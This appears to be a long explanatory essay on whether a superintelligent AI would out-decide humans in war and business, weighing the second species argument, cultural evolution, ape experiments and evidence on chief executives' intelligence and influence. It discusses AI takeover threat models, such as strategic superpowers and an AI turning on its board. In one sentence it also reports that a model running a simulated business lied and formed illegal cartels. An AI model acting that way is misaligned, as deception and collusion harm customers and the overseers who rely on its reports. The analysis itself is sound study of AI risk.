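# Would superhuman general intelligence bring superhuman decision-making in war and business?

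## What the question asks and the steps in the argument

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on the assumption that a system more intelligent than people would also beat them in war, business and politics. Suppose an AI system does better research in every science than any living scientist, and the board of an airline makes it chief executive. The system sets fares, orders aircraft, bargains with the unions and responds to whatever the other airlines do. Does the airline outperform them? Or suppose a government gives the same system command of a military campaign. Does that government win?

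Whether superhuman general intelligence would bring superhuman decision-making in war and business depends partly on what "more intelligent" means and partly on facts about airlines and wars. The argument for yes is that running an airline is mostly thinking, and the system thinks better than anyone. But nobody puts physicists in command of armies because they are good at physics, and even a well-run airline can go bankrupt when the price of fuel doubles.

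### The terms

*General intelligence* is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task, rather than only one. The philosopher Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, uses the phrase in nearly the same way, to mean common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. A chess program that beats every living player still lacks general intelligence, because it can't do unrelated tasks such as planning a dinner.

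*Strategic skill* is the ability to choose and carry out actions that succeed against or among other agents who are also choosing. It differs from engineering skill because a rival airline, unlike a bridge, behaves differently when someone has understood it.

A *competitive domain* is an activity, such as war, business or elections, in which one party's result depends on how well it does relative to others. Some competitive domains are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two candidates run for one seat. Many are not zero-sum. For example, two airlines can both grow if more people fly.

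*Superhuman* means better than the best humans at a stated task. This is ambiguous, because "the best humans" might be one person, an organisation, or an organisation with its own AI tools. A system could easily beat a lone expert but lose to a company whose staff all use AI.

### Better at everything, or better at most things anyone has measured

"Superhuman general intelligence" can mean being better than people at everything (the strong reading) or at most measured cognitive tasks (the weaker reading).

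The strong reading goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted by Bostrom). Choosing a strategy is an intellectual activity, so a machine that fits Good's description chooses strategies better than any person, and the answer to the question is yes by definition. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post about which AI milestones matter most, grants this point in one line of its question-and-answer section.

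That yes is less informative than it looks. We would have to check how well a machine does at strategy before we could know that it fitted the description, so the description is no evidence about strategy. A definition also can't create room for improvement where none exists. No machine is superhuman at noughts and crosses, for example, because competent people already play it perfectly. Finally, Good compared his machine with a single person, whereas an airline competes with other airlines, each made up of many people.

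*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as a system that "exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This definition leaves a small gap, because a system could exceed humans in "virtually all" domains and still be mediocre at statecraft.

On the weaker reading, the question is still open, because the tasks that people measure are not a representative sample of the tasks that matter. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, define strategic decisions as commitments of resources and courses of action that shape long-term performance, such as entering a new market. They say these decisions are hard because the parts depend on one another, the stakes are high, commitments cannot be fully undone, feedback is late and noisy, and there may be no precedent. A graduate physics question has almost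 none of these features. It stands alone and has an answer key, which makes it convenient for testing. A system could therefore lead on nearly every test in use without anyone knowing how good it is at strategy.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, make a similar distinction between kinds of work. They argue that an engineer's design or a programmer's code can be judged on its own merits, while nobody can judge a company's or a country's strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. A reader of the essay objected that science has long-range strategy too. The mathematician Hamilton outlined a route to the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture when it was far from obvious that the route would work, and Perelman later turned it into a proof. The objection is fair, and it means that the airline's new chief executive, having outdone every scientist,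 must already be able to plan under uncertainty. But Hamilton, unlike strategists in war and business, had no opponent trying to make his plan fail.

### Strategizing as a power of its own

Bostrom lists strategizing as a separate ability. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, names the six "cognitive superpowers" that he thinks would matter most to an AI system trying to control the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing is the power to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. A system has one of these superpowers only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI system could fall far short of that standard and still run an airline well enough to drive every competitor out of business.

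The same guide notes that AI systems might have very different skills, so a system could have one superpower and lack another. But on Bostrom's account, a few strong skills can produce the rest. A system that is very good at AI research might build its own social skills, for instance, and a good enough one could also build strategic skill. This is a more careful claim than saying that intelligence is the same as strategic skill.

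*Not all capabilities will be created equal* raises a doubt about that route. In a very fast cycle of AI research, a system would have to learn almost everything it knew about people without interacting with live people during training. Perhaps no system can reach superhuman strategic skill that way with realistic resources. The paper treats this as possible in principle but not plausible.

The post mainly proposes a different milestone to watch for, "strategically superhuman" agents. These are AI systems that outdo even the most capable *groups* of people at planning and carrying out strategy in the real world. The post proposes this milestone because terms like "artificial general intelligence" do not identify the abilities that could lead humanity to lose control over events. The relevant skills are those of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting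 people and organisations, persuading, delegating, building coalitions, and planning robustly over years while adjusting to events. An agent would not need full generality, since it could pay people to do tasks it cannot do itself, such as solving a Rubik's Cube by hand.

A commenter on the post raised an awkward problem. If people themselves use powerful AI, then the best human groups get better, and the bar rises with them. AI could in that case become arbitrarily powerful without any agent ever crossing it. The writer replied that human strategic capacity moves all the time anyway: somebody invented crowdfunding, and people could suddenly coordinate in ways they could not before. The commenter pressed on. If the bar can move, then keeping it ahead of the machines looks like an obvious way out. The writer accepted this as a possibility but did not put much hope in it, since AI agents could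 copy most of the tools and methods that strengthen people. (Brain-computer interfaces and genetically enhanced children would be exceptions.)

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes the same observation about "human level" in general. An AI agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who also had image generators. The milestone is still useful even though the bar moves, but "strategically superhuman" is incomplete without a date and a named opponent.

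A second commenter on the post pointed out that a small agent on a laptop, with little money, would hardly amount to a defeat for humanity. The writer answered that strategic action, in the post's sense, includes having the means to act, so a laptop agent without resources is not strategically superhuman however well it reasons. That definition is sensible for someone tracking danger, but it combines skill and resources, and the question about the airline is largely about how much skill can replace resources. From here on, "strategic skill" therefore means the skill alone.

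### The four premises

On the weaker reading, getting from "better at most measured tasks" to "wins" takes four steps.

1. General ability brings strategic skill. A system that outdoes people at most cognitive tasks also outdoes them at choosing among other agents who are choosing.
2. The domain has headroom, meaning a substantial distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible.
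3. Better decisions become wins, despite chance and despite unequal resources.
4. People who use AI do not close the gap.

If all four hold in some domain, the AI system will probably win there, even against well-equipped human opponents. Published versions of the argument tend to compress most of these steps into one line. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* restates Bostrom's argument as going straight from the arrival of superintelligence to the claim that some superintelligent agent will probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no other power on Earth could stop it. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to this step. He wrote that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power, an assumption that relies on the comparison between humans and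 other animals such as chimpanzees.

It helps to separate the steps in the argument because people who reject the conclusion reject different steps. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery, but they deny that it would have a strong advantage in strategizing. They argue that the long-run behaviour of large groups of people is close to unpredictable, so extra reasoning power soon stops helping. This is a claim about what any mind could achieve, so it belongs under headroom, although it can look at first like an objection to premise 1. Someone could accept it and still agree that a machine could learn everything there is to learn about strategy.

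Headroom varies widely from task to task. Grace gives the fork as an example of a task with little of it, because most of a fork's value lies in having prongs on a handle, and no designer will make one twice as good. Predicting a chaotic system such as the weather may have little headroom for the opposite reason, that the problem is too hard for anyone. In competitive tasks, being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a lot, and there is always an opponent to outdo, so in one sense headroom never runs out. But in a zero-sum contest, the two sides together gain nothing from the extra skill. Grace guesses that the domains that matter have plenty of headroom, but she calls the question open.

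Whether premise 3 holds depends on more than intelligence. Grace writes that intelligence helps an agent to gain power, and so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. An AI system may start with none of these, and may not even have the legal right to own anything. Failure also doesn't prove a lack of skill, since a superb general with a tenth of the enemy's troops might lose every battle they could not avoid, and a superb investor can lose money for years through bad luck alone.

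Premise 4 changes the opponent to humans with AI. Barak and Edelman insist that the relevant contest is between these humans and AI systems that pursue long-term plans, and they picture two firms, one run by an AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, and everything ending up as it was. Premise 4 fails completely if every airline can hire the same system on the same terms. It is more plausible if human managers are too slow to use the system's advice, or do not trust it.

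Each of the four is a matter of degree and can hold strongly in one domain and weakly in another. A long horizon (the time before a decision's result is known) may weaken several of them at once. A convincing case for AI dominance in share trading would therefore apply only partly to diplomacy.

### The system's aims

Anyone who wants to conclude that advanced AI is dangerous needs one more premise:

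5. The system's aims set it against its rivals.

Premises 1 to 4 don't supply it. A system might be able to win any price war it entered, but have the sole aim of scheduling a hospital's operating theatres well this week. The four premises may all be true of that system without a price war following. Grace gives the smaller example of a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them, and so has no reason to spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. A system might also have the aim without the ability, wanting its rivals' customers very much but failing to get them.

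Careful reconstructions of the risk argument treat an AI's power and its goals separately. A university outline, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists the power to bring the Earth's resources under control as one premise. Another premise is that an intelligent system's abilities do not determine its goals. Grace likewise puts the claim that AI goals will be bad and the claim that AI could overpower humanity in different parts of the argument.

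In the airline case, the board itself makes premise 5 true, at least for the other airlines, because the chief executive's job is to compete with them. Whether the system would also come to work against the board is a separate question, and most worry about AI risk concerns some version of it.

### Where matters stood in autumn 2026

Allen and McDonald report that AI systems had by then passed various human benchmarks in coding, reading comprehension and even doctoral-level science questions. Companies were also testing them on business work. In September 2026, *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) announced a test by the firm Turing in which AI agents do long financial and operational tasks inside a fictional company with more than 1,100 files. These tasks are closer to a finance department's work than to beating a competitor.

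Evidence on strategy is thinner and points in different directions. Allen and McDonald put 34 language models through a business-school simulation and found that leading models of mid-to-late 2025 scored below both earlier models and the average of past MBA students. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH* (an unrelated test with nearly the same name), had 16 models run a simulated start-up for 500 days. Only three ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. The best run ended with $12.6 million, less than the $15.8 million earned by a simple program with fixed rules, although the researchers had searched for settings that made the program do well. They loosely estimate that the most anyone could earn is $2.2 billion, which suggests a lot of room for improvement, at least inside the simulation. Andon Labs, which has AI models run a simulated vending-machine business,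 reported that Claude Opus 5 made more money than any other model it had tested. Gizmodo's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* says the same model also lied and formed illegal cartels. All these results come from simulated companies. It would be much harder to measure how a real firm under an AI chief executive performs against real managers who have the same AI.

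## The comparison with humans and chimpanzees

Davis complained that Bostrom's step from intelligence to power relies on comparing humans with other animals. Grace notes that introductions to AI risk often begin with this comparison. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people are cleverer, and whether any chimpanzees are alive in a hundred years depends mostly on what people do. So if people build something cleverer than themselves, their own survival may depend mostly on what it does.

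If the comparison holds, nobody would need to measure how much room there is to improve on human decisions in war or business, or how much depends on chance, because humans have already met the less clever chimpanzees in an open-ended contest and won completely.

### The second species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page whose main author is Grace, sets the comparison out as an argument. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) The steps are roughly these:

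1. Humans control the fate of other species. Where people and animals want the same land, people usually get it.
2. Humans have this control because of their superior cognitive abilities.
3. AI systems will come to exceed humans in cognitive ability.
4. AI systems will therefore take the place that humans hold now, and humans will lose control of the future.

The computer scientist Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives people power over other species, and that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence. They will therefore, he concludes, have to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. He calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). He told the NZ Herald that gorillas have essentially no future beyond what people allow them.

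Bostrom's version of the comparison bears most directly on strategy. In 2015 he asked why chimpanzees had never flicked the off switch on humanity, though they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this.

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, makes a narrower claim. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) He expects AI systems to become more capable than people at the types of task by which people maintain and exert control. If those systems don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. His full argument has further premises about the systems' goals. (Sam Altman, in a blog post of 2017, thought that two species wanting dominance were bound to conflict, which is likewise a claim about aims.)

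The philosopher Carlsmith gives the shortest version in a 2024 essay, where he says that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. He also mentions a popular variant, which compares the situation to learning that aliens are on their way to Earth, and notes the obvious difference that people get to build the AGIs.

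The first premise is mostly true. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, describes humans as the dominant species for at least several millennia. Their control is incomplete, since people have tried for centuries to get rid of rats without success, but no other animal decides what happens to people the way people decide what happens to gorillas. The third premise is a forecast, and we can grant it here. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that superior cognition *explains* human control.

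### Clever animals and their neighbours

If intelligence brought control, we would expect to see signs of it among other animals. AI Impacts gives elephants and moths as a counterexample. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is not clear that they have dominated moths in any sense.

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses chimpanzees to question whether greater intelligence brings dominance. Chimpanzees share their forests with leopards, which are less intelligent but kill them fairly often. Humans and chimpanzees are only one case, and the writer, who admits to being no expert, knows of no pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the local ecosystem or even lives there safely.

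A defender of the second premise can reply that control has a threshold. Extra intelligence does little for an animal with hooves or a trunk, but once an animal can use its intelligence to make spears and fences, it wins nearly every conflict with animals that can't. Readers of the post proposed various thresholds, including having better weapons than other animals and being able to store food. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The human case now shows only that one threshold exists somewhere below modern humans, so the defender needs a separate reason to expect a second one above them. The post's writer thinks there might well be one, but has seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident of it.

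It also matters which cognitive abilities are being compared. AI Impacts uses the calculator, which is better than every human at sums but controls nothing, to ask which abilities a species must lead in before it dominates. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, lists the calculator among arguments that hardly deserve refutation. He is right about the version he has in mind, which infers that AI will be harmless because calculators are, but his own example shows that AI Impacts' question still needs an answer. Chimpanzees, he writes, probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, and this is "cold comfort" to them. A species can therefore lead in one important dimension of intelligence and still depend on another species for its survival.

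Ngo's wording avoids the calculator problem because he refers only to the tasks through which people exert control. Those tasks presumably include running companies, commanding armies and winning arguments in cabinet meetings. But anyone who uses the argument to show that AI systems would be good at war and business has already assumed that they would be.

### The cultural account

David Chapman offers a rival explanation of human control in a passage from *Better without AI*, which a reader of the forum post quotes. He points out that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. He also does not think that people became innately smarter just before the industrial revolution.

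"No more powerful" is probably too strong. Another reader objected that anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking, grinding and other techniques learned from one another, and that people underestimate how sophisticated hunter-gatherers were. Humans had also spread to most of the continents before anyone farmed. But a weaker version of Chapman's point still holds. Human power grew enormously between the first farms and the first nuclear weapons, while human brains hardly changed.

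*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, gives a detailed account of what did change. According to a summary of the book by a reader of the forum post, people differ from chimpanzees less in raw problem-solving than in their ability to learn from demonstration and to live in large groups. Useful techniques therefore outlive the people who found them and improve over many lifetimes. Biology then adapts to culture. For example, cooking made food easier to digest, which allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, and bigger brains could absorb more culture.

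Some of Henrich's best evidence concerns people who lost access to the right culture. European explorers stranded in places where hunter-gatherers lived comfortably often died unless the locals taught them how to survive. Some isolated populations forgot how to make complicated things such as boats after they shrank below a certain size. In both cases, people's brains had not changed. The reader who summarised the book said he didn't know how to make bronze, even though he had a physics degree.

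Grace reached much the same view without having read Henrich. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order furniture, electronics and drinks from across the ocean. Other people's intelligence, accumulated over thousands of years, produced nearly everything Bob has. He also benefits from much better coordination, since he has banks and instant messaging, while Alice might attend an occasional gathering of several tribes.

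Grace concludes that an AI system as smart as one human, working on its own, should do about as well as a Stone Age genius, and might invent rope. A system twice as smart as any person would not get technology twice as good, because one person adds almost nothing to the common stock, and doubling that contribution would still add very little. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help.

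She allows for exceptions where achievement depends on a few very able people. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, then humanity as a whole can't solve a ten either, and a machine slightly better than the best mathematician overtakes everyone at once. It matters a great deal whether strategy resembles this case or the Manhattan Project. Parts of it look like mathematics, since one general's idea can decide a campaign. But supplying the army also takes thousands of people who know their jobs.

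### Whether the human leap can happen again

Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* goes further than Grace and argues that the leap from chimpanzees to modern humans can't be repeated. He describes it as two steps from zero to one. The first is symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas and pass them on. The second is cumulative technology. Other animals use tools, and some shape simple ones, but only humans build on their ancestors' inventions. He says both steps happened mostly between early humans and today's humans, through culture as much as biology.

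Humanity could go from having no physics to having physics only once. Physicists already predict the motions of the planets with high accuracy, so a superintelligent astronomer could improve the predictions only a little, which would be a far smaller change. Vinding thinks further gains in energy, memory or scientific theory would also be matters of degree, like the gains humanity already makes every year.

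Vinding uses the same reasoning against the idea that an advanced AI system would be as incomprehensible to people as human politics is to chimpanzees. Russell still makes this kind of comparison. In a September 2026 NDTV interview, *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says that chimpanzees can't understand how humans could make them extinct because they can't comprehend nuclear weapons. Vinding's answer draws partly on the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and they can apply economics, game theory and physics to any future mind, however clever.

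That seems right about general principles, but understanding them offers little protection in a contest. The losing side usually understands the winner in general terms. A club chess player, for example, knows what a grandmaster is trying to do but doesn't see the checkmate coming.

A bigger weakness of the zero-to-one claim is that one group can dominate another without any such step. In the nineteenth century industrial states conquered much of Africa and Asia, though people on both sides had language and technology that built on their ancestors' work. The differences in weapons, organisation and wealth were only of degree, but they were large enough to make conquest possible. Vinding may be right that nothing will ever again resemble the invention of language, but that would not keep humans in charge. The conquests do fit the cultural account, however, since there is no good reason to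 think that the conquerors were cleverer as individuals.

### Two experiments with apes

If the cultural account is right, humans should differ from other apes more in how they learn from each other than in how they solve problems alone. Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, picking the larger of two amounts and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

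On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, while the chimpanzees and orangutans got 33% to 36%.

These results support Henrich's account fairly well. Children too young to read were no better than chimpanzees at physical tasks, but were already about twice as good at the skills used to learn from other people. The experiment doesn't show that humans and chimpanzees have equal general problem-solving ability, because most of the chimpanzees were years older than the children, who still had most of their mental growth ahead of them. An adult human would also beat an adult chimpanzee at most of the physical tasks, partly because of brains and partly because of twenty years of culture, and the two are hard to separate.

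The social scores are also open to dispute, because the apes lived in sanctuaries and had to learn from human demonstrators. In *Putting Humans First Is Not Natural*, published in Nautilus, a primatologist objects to studies of this kind, which compare captive chimpanzees from restricted surroundings with free-living Western humans and find the humans superior. If she is right, some of the gap in scores comes from the test.

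*Chimpanzee Choice Rates in Competitive Games Match Equilibrium Game Theory Predictions* (Martin and colleagues, 2014) studied competition, which none of these tasks involved. Six chimpanzees in Japan played simple games in pairs on touch screens. Each animal chose left or right without seeing the other's choice. The seeker won pieces of food if the two choices matched, and the hider won them if the choices differed. The researchers compared the results with those of Japanese students and of men from a village in Guinea, who played similar games without talking and without knowing their opponents' payoffs at the start.

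In a game like this any predictable player loses, so the best strategy in game theory is to choose at random, with particular frequencies. At the *equilibrium* frequencies, neither player can do better by being the only one to change. When all wins pay the same, both players should go left half the time. Suppose instead that a match on the left earns the seeker three pieces of apple and a match on the right earns one, while the hider gets the same reward for any mismatch. If the hider goes left with probability *p*, the seeker can expect 3*p* pieces from going left and 1 − *p* from going right. The hider has to make these equal, or the seeker will favour one side. So 3*p* = 1 − *p*, and the hider should go left only a quarter of the time. The seeker should still go left half the time, even though only the seeker's rewards changed.

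The chimpanzees' choices came very close to the equilibrium frequencies and shifted in the predicted direction when the researchers changed the payoffs. Both groups of humans were further from equilibrium. The researchers tentatively suggest that chimpanzees may have kept or practised a special ability to adjust their choices during competition.

The sample was tiny, and the chimpanzees had years of experience with touch-screen tasks. Equilibrium play is also not always the best play against a particular opponent, since a player who notices that the other side favours the left can win more by exploiting it. And each round had two options and an immediate result, so the games did not test skills such as planning a campaign or holding an alliance together. Still, the result counts against the explanation that humans came to control the fate of chimpanzees by being better at outguessing a single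 opponent, because chimpanzees did better at the purest test of that skill.

### Culture as an advantage for AI

The cultural account, which has so far counted against the second species argument, may also support it, because an AI system does not start where Alice started. Like Bob, today's systems owe most of what they can do to people's accumulated work. Language models learn from more human writing than anyone could read in many lifetimes. One reader of the forum post suggested imagining that somebody in 1950 had the computing power and the code for a modern language model. Without the internet to train it on, they might not have got it to do very much.

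The written record doesn't by itself put AI systems ahead of people, who wrote it and can use it too. To get ahead, AI systems have to use it better or add to it faster, and there are good reasons to think they could. Training a human expert takes twenty or thirty years, while copying a trained model might take minutes. A system that is expert in every field could immediately notice that a result in one field solves a problem in another, where human researchers might take decades. When human experts die, most of their expertise is also lost. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe a near future with billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. This forecast is contested, but it describes the kind of collective advantage that matters according to the cultural account.

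Speed alone might be enough to leave humans far behind. Another reader imagined being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lived normally. After a few of these days, he thought, he would be completely overwhelmed by what he had missed. Although he would still have language, science and an undamaged brain, he would be unable to run an airline.

Grace concedes most of this. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily do better than people at drawing on humanity's stockpile of information and at coordinating with one another. They might then compete even better than the usual argument from individual intelligence suggests. In that case, she says, the mistake in that argument may make little difference to its conclusion.

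Some human knowledge is harder to acquire. People pick up habits and customs by living among other people, and a factory's owner relies on its designers' work without being able to explain much of it. An airline has a lot of this kind of knowledge, such as which suppliers' delivery dates to believe. Grace expects AI systems to be able to acquire it too, if people give them access to the places where it is available.

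Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, but what one copy learns later reaches the others only if somebody has built a way to record it and pass it on. A million copies would probably also share blind spots, which would make them less varied than a million people.

A more serious problem with the chimpanzee comparison is that people can read what AI systems produce, whereas chimpanzees couldn't read human science and so got nothing out of it. People also own the AI systems at present. Grace expects the work of moderately superhuman systems to be sold, like most other work, and so to add to a stock of knowledge that people can also use. A rival airline, for example, could buy the same forecasts. This would no longer hold if the systems withheld their discoveries, or if events moved too fast for anyone to read the reports.

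### How large a gap

The comparison also encourages people to picture AI systems as far above humans. Vinding describes an imaginary scale with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90, Einstein at 100, and AI systems eventually many hundreds of points higher. On this scale, all humans fall within a narrow band near the bottom, which a machine would pass through almost at once.

Vinding checks this picture against chess. Computers first beat human novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. A beginner is rated about 300, and the highest human rating is 2882. Vinding cites estimates of around 3600 for the best possible machine. The best human is therefore more than 2,500 points above a beginner and only about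 700 below the estimated limit.

Vinding warns that chess is only one example, but it does undermine the idea that human ability spans only a narrow range. It is less reassuring about how the weaker side would fare, since by his figures a player rated 700 points lower wins about 1.5% of the time. Chess has no dice and both sides start with the same pieces, so a modest lead in skill is enough to win nearly every game. In wars and price wars, luck plays a part and the sides often start with unequal resources, so the same lead might matter much less.

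The comparison between humans and chimpanzees therefore doesn't show how much cleverer an individual AI system would have to be to beat people. It does support the claim that when one group can do vastly more than another, the more capable group can end up deciding what happens to both. An airline that appoints a chief executive cleverer than any rival manager has gained one very able employee, as the Manhattan Project did when von Neumann joined. If ten thousand copies of that chief executive worked across every department and pooled what they learned, the airline would be much more like the second species in the argument.

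## Whether general ability brings strategic skill

Ten thousand copies of an AI chief executive help an airline only if the original is good at running airlines. According to premise 1, it would be, because general ability brings strategic skill. People are the only general intelligences with a long record of running firms and governments, so we can check the premise against that record. If intelligence made people good strategists, we might expect very intelligent people to be in charge.

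### The Swedish test scores

For decades the Swedish military tested almost every young man in the country, usually at 18, on verbal, numerical and spatial problems. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later jobs. The scores run from 1 to 9, where a 5 is the middle fifth of test-takers and a 9 is the top 4%. Psychologists also interviewed the men who scored 5 or more and gave them a leadership score, based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. These are the averages for some occupations in 2011:

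| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly pay (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
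| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

The average man scores 5.1 on the cognitive test, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Chief executives of the larger firms score about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earn three times as much as the doctors.

Barak and Edelman use these figures to argue that long-range decisions call for less cognitive ability than medicine or law. They think AI systems' main advantage over people will be processing large amounts of information quickly, and that scores like these roughly measure the same ability in humans. If leading companies or countries depended mainly on that ability, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

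That standard is too strict, because no occupation in the table comes near it. It would also imply that cognitive ability is not the key to medicine or economics. Comparing executives with doctors is more informative, but the result depends on the size of the firm. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) used the same tests for 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 became chief executives. In Swedish companies with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.2 billion), the chief executives averaged 7.2, nearly as high as doctors, at 7.5. Engineers averaged 7.1 and lawyers 6.7. The chief executives of these large companies were still far from exceptional, since 17% of men scored higher than the median among them.

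### Christiano's replies

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that this was the weakest point of Barak and Edelman's essay. He gave four reasons for thinking the scores are almost no evidence of how much ability matters. Competent chief executives are quite smart, even if they are not at the extreme. Cognitive ability takes many forms that correlate only modestly, so the people who are best at one are rarely the best at another. Executives also rely on a huge amount of real-world experience. And companies don't always choose the people who would do the job best.

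The Swedish studies mostly support him. Scores rise steadily with the size of the firm, and politicians' scores rise at each step from candidate to member of parliament. Elected politicians also outscore their own brothers, and that gap is about 70% as large as their lead over the population, so family background can't explain most of that lead.

Christiano's point about separate abilities is harder to check, because the test measured only a few of them. The cognitive and leadership scores correlate at 0.34, which is modest, although the psychologists saw each man's cognitive result before they interviewed him. Adams and colleagues found that a similar interview score predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive score did. (Height helped too. One centimetre was worth about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.)

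The evidence that selection is imperfect is stronger. Men who had inherited the top job in a family firm scored about 0.27 standard deviations below chief executives of other firms of similar size, though the gap is roughly half as large within the same industry. Adams and colleagues also combined the two scores with height into one measure. For every chief executive of a very large company, more than a hundred men in other management jobs scored higher on that measure than the median chief executive.

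Barak and Edelman anticipated this objection. They doubt that companies, given what they pay chief executives, would keep passing over smarter candidates who would do better. Adams and colleagues suggest that companies might, because a board may prefer a candidate with a proven record to a more talented one without it, and luck helps decide who gets the early jobs in which people build a record.

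Christiano thought that chief executives' high pay, above-average intelligence and transferable skills suggested, if anything, that ability matters a lot. The pay is weak evidence, because the three traits in the Swedish data account for only about a tenth of the pay premium in the largest companies. Most of the premium reflects something else, perhaps experience, bargaining power or some talent that nobody tests at 18. Barak and Edelman also doubt that leadership skills transfer so well. Their example is Steve Jobs, who was far more successful at Apple than at his other computer company, NeXT.

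### How a real effect can look small

A calculation shows why leaders can be only moderately clever even if cleverness helps. If cognitive ability and strategic skill correlate at 0.3 and both follow a bell curve, people who are *z* standard deviations above the mean in one are, on average, 0.3 × *z* above the mean in the other. If large firms hired people three standard deviations above the mean in strategic skill, the top 0.1%, those people would average only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, which is close to the Swedish figure of 0.85.

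In this example, ability still makes a large difference to a person's chances. Someone of average ability has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being at least three standard deviations above average in strategic skill. For someone three standard deviations above average in ability, the chance is about 1 in 72, roughly 17 times as high. But few people have that much ability, so most of the best strategists come from the much larger group who are bright but not exceptional.

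The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a different assumption about hiring would change it. If boards choose badly, and the executives they hire are only 1.5 standard deviations above average in strategic skill, a correlation of about 0.57 would produce the same Swedish figure. The data are also consistent with ability doing nothing for strategy and boards simply liking clever candidates, because the scores don't measure how well executives did the job.

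### How much chief executives affect their firms

Christiano suspected that economists had already studied whether the ability of chief executives greatly affects their companies. Management researchers have long argued about a related quantity, the "CEO effect". Quigley et al. (2021) define it as how much of the variation in firms' performance is explained by differences between chief executives, after allowing for the firms' circumstances. *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2016) reports that most earlier estimates were near 15%.

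Chance alone can produce a figure of that size. Suppose that chief executives have no effect on profits, which go up and down at random, and that each serves five years. Some will have three or four good years and others none, so their five-year averages will differ. The variance of an average of five random results is a fifth of the variance of a single result, so a researcher who credited every difference in averages to the chief executives would conclude that they explained about 20% of performance.

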